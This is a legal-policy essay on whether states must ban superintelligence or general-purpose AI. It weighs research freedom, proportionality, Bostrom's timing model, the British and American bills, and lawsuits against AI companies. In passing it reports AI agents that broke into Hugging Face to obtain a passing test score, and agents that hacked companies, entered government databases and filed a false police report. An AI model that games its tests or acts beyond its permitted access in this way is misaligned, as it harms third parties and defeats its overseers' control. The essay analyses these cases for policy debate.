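Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China and almost every European country have ratified this treaty. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

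The most detailed reading of the article is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). The Committee thinks researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, but within limits. States may restrict applications of science to keep products safe, and how scientists conduct research, especially to protect the people they study. Restrictions on the content of research are harder to defend, because the state then bears "a strict burden of justification".

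Some AI proposals restrict the methods researchers may use, and some also restrict what they may study. A cap on computing power mainly restricts methods, since researchers could study any topic but could not run the largest experiments. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. That restricts the content of research, so a government would need stronger evidence to justify it.

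Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law guarantees freedom of research. It has no clause letting parliament restrict that freedom by ordinary statute, so parliament can restrict research only to protect another interest that the constitution protects. Human life qualifies, so the duty to protect life could justify limiting research. In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld rules on genetically modified organisms, though it accepted that they restricted researchers. It said that parliament had a special duty of care while the long-term effects of genetic engineering remained unsettled. Unlike a ban on developing general AI, those rules let the research continue.

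### Computer code as speech

American developers would probably argue that a ban violates the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2 to 1 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression. Officials therefore could not require a licence that they had wide discretion to refuse. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

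*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) limits this argument. Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit ruled against him. It agreed that code can be speech, but pointed out that code also makes a computer do something. If the government restricts code because of what it does, rather than the ideas in it, the restriction need only serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

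A law against very large training runs would restrict what computers do, so *Corley* suggests that judges would uphold it. Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, also resemble speech less than Bernstein's program did, because nobody can read them to learn an idea. A ban on publishing papers about training methods would be much harder to defend, since a paper has no effect until somebody acts on it.

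### Property, business and trade

Companies would also seek compensation for their losses. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business. Neither gives a company a right to keep selling something dangerous. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at Dunblane in 1996, Britain banned most handguns. The government paid for surrendered guns but not for lost business, and in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2000) the European Court of Human Rights rejected a gun distributor's complaint about its lost business.

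Germany's nuclear phase-out is a closer comparison, because nuclear power was useful as well as risky. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, parliament set a closing date for every reactor. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016. It accepted that parliament could respond to the public's changed attitude to the risk, even without new evidence about German reactors. But it required compensation for some of the companies' losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros, which also ended a claim that the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought before an international investment tribunal.

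A ban on superintelligence would mostly cost companies future profits from a product that nobody has built, though some data centres might lose value. Banning general-purpose AI would destroy existing businesses, so companies' legal claims against the state would be far larger. In both cases, a successful claim would probably require the state to pay compensation, not to allow the technology.

Foreign governments might also challenge a ban under trade law. When France banned asbestos from 1997, Canada, which exported it, argued that safe-handling rules would have been enough. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that France could choose its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of the health risk altogether, and safe-handling rules would have left some of it. A government defending a ban on superintelligence could argue that licensing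 would also leave some risk. But it would have to rely on a forecast of harm, whereas doctors already knew that asbestos causes cancer.

### The four steps of proportionality

Courts word the test differently, but it usually has four steps. The state must have a legitimate aim, the measure must help to achieve it, any less restrictive measure must be less effective, and the harm to people's rights must not outweigh the benefit.

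A ban on superintelligence would easily pass the first step, since protecting life is clearly a legitimate aim. It would probably pass the second in any country with large AI laboratories, because a measure only has to help achieve its aim. It would fail the second step if a court accepted that a national ban would make rivals speed up enough to raise the total risk.

Necessity, the third step, is harder to show because a strict staged licence might protect people just as well as a ban. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to choose the least restrictive of the measures "reasonably capable" of achieving the aim. The government could use France's argument and say that it wants no risk at all from such systems. Developers would also lose little from a ban if the licensing authority would refuse every application anyway. A court would therefore probably accept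 either policy for now, as long as parliament reviewed the ban when the science changed.

The fourth step depends on what people would lose under a ban. Developers could still build other AI, and nobody relies on a superintelligence today. Both points favour the ban, unless the future benefits are so large that giving them up would itself lead to many deaths.

A ban on general-purpose AI has the same legitimate aim but would do less to achieve it, because today's products are less dangerous. It might still help indirectly by depriving companies of the money and experience they need to build something more dangerous.

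A ban on general-purpose AI fails the necessity test because a government could instead limit further training, leave existing models in use, and require the safeguards that OpenAI left off in the tests before the Hugging Face break-in. The balance of benefits and harms is also poor, because hundreds of millions of people already use these products. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies a "strong presumption" against measures that reduce people's existing enjoyment of science.

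### Lives that AI might save

If a state must protect life, opponents of a ban can argue that it should count the people AI might save as well as those it might kill. A ban might delay a cancer treatment by decades, and patients whom the treatment could have saved would die in the meantime.

The law gives the possible medical benefits of general AI less weight than ethics might. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Bulgaria did not violate cancer patients' right to life by refusing them an experimental product that no country had authorised. If dying patients have no right to a treatment that already exists, they are unlikely to have a right to one that a future AI might discover. A government may still reasonably consider these benefits when it chooses a policy.

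McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, made an early legal case against prohibition. He thought people feared uncontrollable machines because they mistakenly expected AI to share human malevolence. He also thought AI might lengthen lives and act as a "fire alarm" by warning governments about dangers from other technologies. He wanted the United States to fund research into AI that would not harm people.

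In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), McGinnis added that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous and that a country could not verify whether others had stopped. He again preferred subsidies for safe AI.

McGinnis's point about malevolence does not answer the main worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so only to get a passing score. His doubts about regulators are more persuasive, since a computing threshold would miss an algorithm developed on a small machine. But his own proposal has the same problem, because an official who cannot recognise dangerous research will also struggle to decide which research is safe enough to subsidise. Regulators in other fields have also long had to deal with uncertain risks, as a Lawfare article points out in reply to a similar argument.

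### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger, has quantified the case for developing superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, they would live about 1,400 more years on average.

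Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the inequality would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33%, which is still far more than any safety regulator would tolerate.

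Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes about one percentage point of risk. But in the model, people have 40 years left on average, so 2.5% of them die each year. That is more than the reduction in risk, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. In the simplest version of his formula, the best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

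A death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short wait, however. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. The rate is this low because so many people are young. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best wait for a 10% risk from nothing to nearly five years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the case for launching immediately depends on the 2.5% rate.

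In more complicated versions, Bostrom allows for people's caution, noting that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. This lengthens the wait, while giving extra weight to the old and the sick shortens it. He thinks safety research would go fastest once researchers had a finished AGI to study, so in many versions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

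Bostrom does not claim that his analysis settles policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a very long delay. An opening note in the forum version warns that other important factors are missing too. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

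Bostrom's paper is a better argument against a legal duty to ban AGI permanently than against a duty to regulate it strictly. He suggests that allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than banning it outright, though he doubts that officials could write precise enough standards. He also accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer for AGI if medicine found a treatment for ageing without it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps biologists without being a general AI, so a ban on superintelligence would still allow some of the medical benefits.

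### Risk without consent

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may live longer by having a dangerous operation than by refusing it. But the patient can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on more than eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it.

On this view, a benefit to some people does not justify a risk of death that others never accepted. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even though the average life expectancy of the six would rise. Bostrom's inequality does not account for this objection, because it adds up years of life regardless of who bears the risk.

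Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state could not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, even if the passengers would probably die anyway. But that case concerned a state deliberately killing people, which is different from a government failing to stop an AI company. The principle would be more relevant if the government itself launched a system it expected to kill many people.

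The law cannot require everyone's consent to every risk, or nobody could drive a car or open a power station. In *Kalkar*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that citizens must bear the small risk that remains after proper precautions. People generally accept such risks because they are low, because most people benefit, and because an elected parliament can change the rules. Superintelligence might benefit most people, but a 10% chance of extinction is not low, and one country's parliament cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world.

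Someone dying of cancer could object that she never consented to a ban either. Her complaint is weaker than that of a person endangered by AI, because the law usually treats exposing someone to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue her from an existing one. But a government that took her complaint seriously would fund other medical research during the ban.

### An ordinary cost-benefit case

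One can also accept that benefits matter and still conclude that governments do too little. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, as Bostrom does, and use governments' standard methods for judging road safety or pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

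1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = about 17%

Spread evenly, the risk of a catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of nine billion people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. According to Shulman and Thornley, this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Even such a small risk can justify a large budget. If a programme cut the 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent 340,000 deaths on average among 340 million Americans. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars, so the programme would be worth about 4.4 trillion dollars.

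The weakest part of the calculation is the 10% for AI, which is one person's judgement, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. But even 1% would justify a good deal of spending on safety. Their method doesn't specifically favour a ban, because an economist would also have to subtract the benefits lost under a ban. It is most useful for arguing against a government that does almost nothing and gives cost as the reason.

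### Whether enforcement needs mass surveillance

A ban could also threaten privacy. Bostrom fears that a government might have to build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause, and that this could push society toward totalitarianism. He also worries that a national security exemption would move AI work into military projects with less public oversight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and arms treaties did not make them totalitarian. They would forbid governments to build superintelligence too, which partly answers the worry about military projects. They also think inspectors could monitor the chips in large data centres without watching the public.

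Enforcing limits on chips by counting processors in warehouses would probably reveal little about anyone's private life. Enforcing a ban on research would be far more intrusive, because officials might have to read scientists' messages to find out whether they were working on a forbidden algorithm. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed states to intercept communications in bulk, but only with independent authorisation and supervision, and found that Britain's system fell short.

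Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act before people can build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. But their proposal includes stopping research on algorithms, the part whose enforcement is most likely to require surveillance.

### Between too little protection and too much

German law sets a lower limit on state action through the minimum-protection test and an upper limit through proportionality. Parliament may normally choose any policy between these limits, so it has a duty to ban general AI only if every weaker policy would fail the minimum-protection test and the ban itself would be proportionate.

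States have no legal duty to ban general-purpose AI, because a ban would restrict competing rights too much. They may still have a duty to regulate it.

Competing rights limit the duty to ban superintelligence but don't remove it. A proportionate ban would cover only systems that nobody can show to be controllable, leave scientists free to publish where possible, and require parliament to review it regularly. The state might also have to compensate some companies. The duty to ban AGI is less clear because AGI's benefits would come sooner and its danger would be less direct. A ban would be easier to justify if researchers showed that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence.

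These rights also affect the choice between a ban and a licence. If a strict licence would protect people as well as a ban would, proportionality favours the licence. A government that chose licensing could then argue that it had respected the rights on both sides.

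## Who could enforce the duty: parliaments, courts and treaty bodies

Premise 5 is that some institution can hold the state to its duty. In 2026, politicians in London and Washington proposed bans on superintelligence, and campaigners asked a Californian court to freeze the work of five AI companies. No one is known to have asked a court to order a government to ban general AI.

A parliament would have difficulty enforcing the duty because it is usually the body that would have to pass the ban. Its members can question and embarrass ministers, but no one can force a majority that does not want a ban to vote for one.

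### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had published its draft of the bill by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write the draft, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* records. Pinsent Masons quoted the bill's definition of superintelligence when Sobel introduced it, and the only difference from the draft's definition is "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill and the draft also both create new offences and a duty to seek a treaty, so the draft is probably a good guide to the rest of the bill.

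The draft would make it a crime to intentionally develop superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would also criminalise work that carries a substantial risk of producing such a system, if a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead.

ControlAI added a list of "precursor skills" because prosecutors could rarely prove that an unfinished system would one day defeat the army. The skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and designing or obtaining dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. If a company's work materially improves one of these skills, section 8 presumes that the risk was substantial.

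The list also makes the bill much broader than its title suggests. New models are often better at hacking than earlier ones, so a company that trained one could face the presumption even if the model was nowhere near superintelligent. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company acted unreasonably. But deliberately training a model to hack by itself would count as intentional development, apparently even if the company only wanted to test its customers' security, because good intentions are not a legal defence.

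Section 14 would bar companies from trying to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research, such as designing and training new models, unless a person approved each important stage in advance. The purpose is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

An individual who developed a superintelligence, or broke the ban on automated research, could go to prison for life. The maximum fine for a company would be £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the offence continued, the court could add daily fines. It would also have to confiscate the models and equipment involved and normally order their destruction.

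These penalties would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom, so a company that did all its training in Texas would commit no offence.

For premise 5, the most interesting clauses are those addressed to the government. The home secretary must "seek to secure" a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting on it at least every six months, and keep emergency plans. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so ministers could not build a superintelligence themselves. If Parliament passed these clauses, a court could probably rule against a home secretary who never held the meetings, but it would be much harder to show that a home secretary had not tried hard enough to get a treaty.

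Parliament is unlikely to pass these bills. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach".

### Ministers and peers

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the first debate, on 8 January, and said he feared that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium.

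Hunt's best argument was a precedent from embryo research. A committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only two days. Britain had settled on a limit before anyone could reach it, and Hunt thought Britain could do the same for superintelligence.

Other peers doubted that a moratorium would work. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Tarassenko believed, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham's greater fear was that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build a superintelligence first while Britain held back. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable, but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president.

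Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended its policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. She said that the AI Security Institute had worked with the companies to test more than 30 models, and she declined to speculate about new laws. She argued that leading in AI development "is the way that will keep us safest of all". Lord Clement-Jones had already objected that rules on use are no help against a system that people can no longer control.

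Tarassenko also asked the government to consider compelling companies to open their models to the institute, whose testing depends on voluntary agreements. This smaller point would matter more in court, because the European Court of Human Rights requires compulsory rules for dangerous industries and a claimant could use his request as evidence that Britain does too little. The request would support a claim for a testing law, but not for a ban.

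None of the peers argued that Britain was already breaking the law by allowing the research. Hunt spoke of a "responsibility to seek some kind of international agreement". Sobel similarly wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that governments have "the right and responsibility to protect their citizens from such risks". He cited no treaty or statute, relying instead on Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation for the most powerful models. British courts do not enforce manifesto promises.

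Sobel has also called superintelligence a national security threat. That may persuade ministers, but it is a poor basis for a lawsuit because judges usually let the government decide what national security requires.

### The American bills

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

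People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it is unclear how officials would destroy one that had escaped human control.

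Like Sobel, Sanders argues from political responsibility. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he thinks it "irresponsible for society to allow" AI companies to continue when their own leaders admit they are losing control. He has not claimed Congress is legally obliged to stop them, and after *DeShaney* he would have little constitutional basis to do so.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterm elections, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the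 world a "hoax".

The Frontier Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would not require the secretary to suspend the work, so a secretary who chose not to would probably break no law. Congress could write that the secretary "shall" suspend such work, but *Castle Rock* shows that American judges may still treat the decision as discretionary.

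### The San Francisco lawsuit

In September, Kang (2026) asked in the legal publication Law360 whether anyone could sue over an existential threat before disaster struck. Four non-profit organisations tried on 12 November, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court.

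The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another rule. The groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Judges have traditionally applied that idea to things like factory fumes.

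The plaintiffs' complaint describes AI agents that hacked companies, got into government databases and submitted a false police report, according to their press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, published in the Orlando Advocate. The complaint also quotes AI executives on the danger AI could pose to humanity. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the complaint, told Common Dreams that it is "patently illegal" for companies to release products they know are unsafe.

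The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing and deploying new frontier models. The order would also cover systems that continuously improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader. A judge granting this order would have to define which models it covered as precisely as a legislature would, because companies have to know what an injunction forbids.

The groups must first show standing. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that AI threatens, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association fighting an insurer's policy, provided the spending was not preparation for the lawsuit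 itself. The US Supreme Court was stricter in a 2024 case about abortion pills, which probably helps explain why the groups sued in a state court.

The companies had not set out a defence when the groups filed the lawsuit. Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond, the Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The lawsuit did not by itself restrict anyone, and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Tom's Guide noted that month in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

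The incidents are the groups' strongest material, since courts have been more willing to act on demonstrable dangers. But a judge convinced by them might order only better isolation of the agents that companies test. To justify freezing all frontier development, the groups must also persuade the court that no lesser order would work. They allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The companies could reply by citing OpenAI's finding that its usual safeguards make such attacks much less likely.

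Some American states are using the courts in the same way. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, and its Attorney General called ChatGPT "a dangerous public nuisance". In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

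OpenAI told Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that policy should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. An injunction against OpenAI alone would indeed leave its competitors free to continue. But the state lawsuits make it harder for a government to say that it cannot act until the legislature passes a new law.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who lives in Hawaii, made a similar attempt in May 2025, when he sued OpenAI in the same federal court in Hawaii that had dismissed the collider case. He had already spent two years working with state legislators on failed bills to regulate AI. He sought an order keeping the company's products out of the state until it could show that it had taken comprehensive safety measures.

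In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025), Hunt sued OpenAI for public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and breach of the public trust doctrine. He explained in his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban, and that OpenAI could end the pause by keeping its own promises, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

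OpenAI replied that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. The five companies in San Francisco may well use the same arguments, although the groups there can cite several break-ins that happened after Hunt sued.

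The public trust claim comes closest to a duty of the state. Under the doctrine, a government holds natural resources such as water in trust for the public. Hunt argued that Hawaii had already developed the legal framework he needed, and cited a 2024 settlement, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). The settlement resolved a suit by 13 young people against Hawaii's transport department, which agreed to plan for a transport system with no net emissions by 2045. But a settlement is not a court ruling, and because the defendant was the state, the case would be a better precedent for suing Hawaii than for suing OpenAI.

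On 17 September 2025, the court issued an order on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The claimant then filed an amended complaint and asked for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). No known ruling in the case decides whether AI is dangerous enough to stop.

Neither Hunt's lawsuit nor the San Francisco one tests whether a state must ban general AI, because the defendants are companies and the claims rest on ordinary business and injury law. If the San Francisco groups win, the court will have found that the companies broke California law, but not that California or the United States broke any duty by letting them. If the groups lose, a state could still have a duty to ban general AI, because nuisance law may not cover a danger that human rights law requires the state to deal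 with.

The cases could still affect a later claim against a government. If Californian judges stopped a dangerous project under existing law, the United States could tell an international body that its law already protected its people. It could not make that argument if the judges decided that existing law offered no remedy until after a catastrophe.

### Two American climate cases

American climate litigation is the best guide to what would happen if someone sued the federal government over AI. To have standing in a federal court, a claimant must show that she has a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order is likely to relieve it.

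In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in Oregon in 2015, 21 young people sued the US government. They argued that it had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing of the danger, and so had violated their constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2020 by 2 votes to 1. The majority accepted that some of the young people had suffered real injuries, and that the evidence of the government's role in causing them was enough to justify a trial. The claim failed on the third part because a judge enforcing such an order would have to supervise the country's energy policy for many years, and the separation of powers leaves those decisions to Congress and the president. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that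 shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches.

The young people then asked the court only to declare that the government was violating their rights. The Ninth Circuit ordered the trial judge to dismiss that version too, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which had lasted almost ten years without a trial.

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, filed in May 2025, 22 young people tried to avoid the problem by challenging only three of President Trump's executive orders, which promoted fossil fuels. After a two-day hearing in Montana, Judge Dana Christensen found overwhelming evidence that fossil fuels were changing the climate. But he dismissed the case in October 2025 because he thought *Juliana* bound him. To enforce an injunction, he would have had to monitor an unknown number of decisions by federal agencies. The young people appealed.

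An advocate of an AI ban could argue that a judge could supervise her remedy far more easily than one involving fossil fuels, because only a few companies train the largest models, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. But no American court can order Congress to pass a statute, and the president cannot create a new crime by himself. A claimant could instead follow the approach in *Lighthiser* and challenge Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Striking down the order would still not create a licensing system, so the judge might well conclude that winning would not protect her.

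She would also find it harder than the young people did to show injury, the first part of standing. They could point to smoke, heat and floods, but no superintelligence has yet injured anybody. Even if she overcame these obstacles, she would still have to find a constitutional duty that *DeShaney* does not exclude.

A claim under a statute would have better prospects. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a law requires, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* the Supreme Court made standing easier to establish because the claimant was a state suing under the Clean Air Act. Congress has not yet required a regulator to refuse licences for uncontrollable AI, but if it did, a state might be able to enforce that requirement.

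### What a European claim would need

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only from people who claim to be victims of a violation, so nobody can sue on behalf of the public. This makes it difficult to complain about a danger that everyone shares. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough, but let their association proceed. A complaint about AI would therefore probably have a better chance if an association brought it. However, the court made this exception because of special features of climate change, and might not extend it to AI.

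A claimant must also use the courts of her own country first, and must normally be within the territory of the state she complains about. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the Strasbourg court rejected a climate complaint that six young people from Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other states. They had not tried the Portuguese courts, and the other states had no jurisdiction over them. On this reasoning, somebody in Lisbon could not complain to the court that Britain had failed to control a laboratory in London.

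A Londoner could take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, but English courts would give her little help before she got there. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to violate the Convention, including by failing to act. Section 6(6) exempts a failure to introduce a bill in Parliament. She could therefore complain that ministers were not using powers they already had, but not that they had refused to propose a ban.

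At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the applicant would have to prove that the danger was ascertainable and close enough for Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights to apply, and that Britain's measures, including its voluntary testing, were inadequate. If she won, the judgment would bind Britain under international law. The government would still choose how to comply, supervised by a committee of the other member states, and Parliament could respond by passing a licensing law.

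The process is also slow. The Swiss women first approached their government in November 2016 and won in April 2024. The court can issue urgent interim orders where there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it refused to issue one before the launch of the Large Hadron Collider.

Germany offers a quicker route and a stronger remedy. Anyone who shows that the state may be violating their own rights can bring a constitutional complaint. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that people could meet this test even though climate change affected nearly everyone else. The court ruled about a year after the first of the young complainants filed, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law.

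A German claimant could probably give the coherent account of the danger that the collider ruling requires. She would then have to show that existing rules were plainly inadequate. The government would cite the EU's AI Act, but she could reasonably reply that new legislation is needed because the Act mostly exempts research until a model reaches the market. Even if she won, the court would at most declare the law inadequate and set a deadline for changing it, and parliament would decide whether to enact a ban.

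### Complaints to the Human Rights Committee

People outside Europe can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but only about a state that has joined the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. More than 110 states have joined, including Germany, Canada and Australia. The United States, China and Britain, whose decisions on general AI may matter most, have not joined, so the Committee cannot hear individuals' complaints against them.

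Where individuals can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, the claimant must be personally affected and must first have tried her national courts. The Committee's decisions in *Teitiota* and *Billy* suggest that it would accept a claim about a slow-moving threat to life in principle, then ask how soon the threat would arrive and what the state was doing about it. The Committee took about three years to decide *Billy*.

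If the claimant won, the Committee would publish its "views" and normally give the state 180 days to report on what it had done. The views are not legally binding, although the Committee says states must consider them in good faith. The Committee has never told a government to ban a civilian technology, and in an AI case it would most plausibly ask the state to assess the danger and supervise its developers.

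The Committee can still question the United States and Britain, because every party to the Covenant must report regularly on its compliance. Campaign groups can submit their own evidence, and the Committee then publishes its criticisms. A group could ask the Committee to say that Article 6 requires binding rules for AI laboratories. This would cost little, and the group would not have to prove standing, but a government can ignore the Committee's conclusions.

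States can also complain about each other under Article 41 of the Covenant if both have accepted the procedure, as the United States and Britain have. The procedure ends in a report and an offer to mediate, and no state is known to have used it.

### The International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Individuals, campaign groups and single governments cannot request one themselves, so advocates of a ban would need a state to lead the effort in the Assembly, as Vanuatu did on climate change. No country can veto the Assembly's request. The Assembly requested the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, although most of the nuclear powers voted against it.

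UN agencies can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but only about their own work. When the World Health Organization asked about nuclear weapons, the court refused to answer because the legality of weapons was outside the agency's remit. The court might also refuse a question about superintelligence from a telecommunications or health agency.

The wording of the question would affect the court's answer. If the Assembly asked whether international law prohibits superintelligence, the court would probably find no such rule, because states have made none. If it asked what states must do to prevent serious harm from AI developed on their territory, the court could build on the no-harm rule and its climate opinion. It might then say that states must assess the danger, supervise private laboratories and cooperate. The climate opinion came 28 months after the Assembly's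 request, which could be a long time in AI development.

An opinion would not bind anyone, though courts elsewhere could rely on it. A German judge might use it to decide how much protection the constitution requires, but in the United States it could not make up for the lack of a statute.

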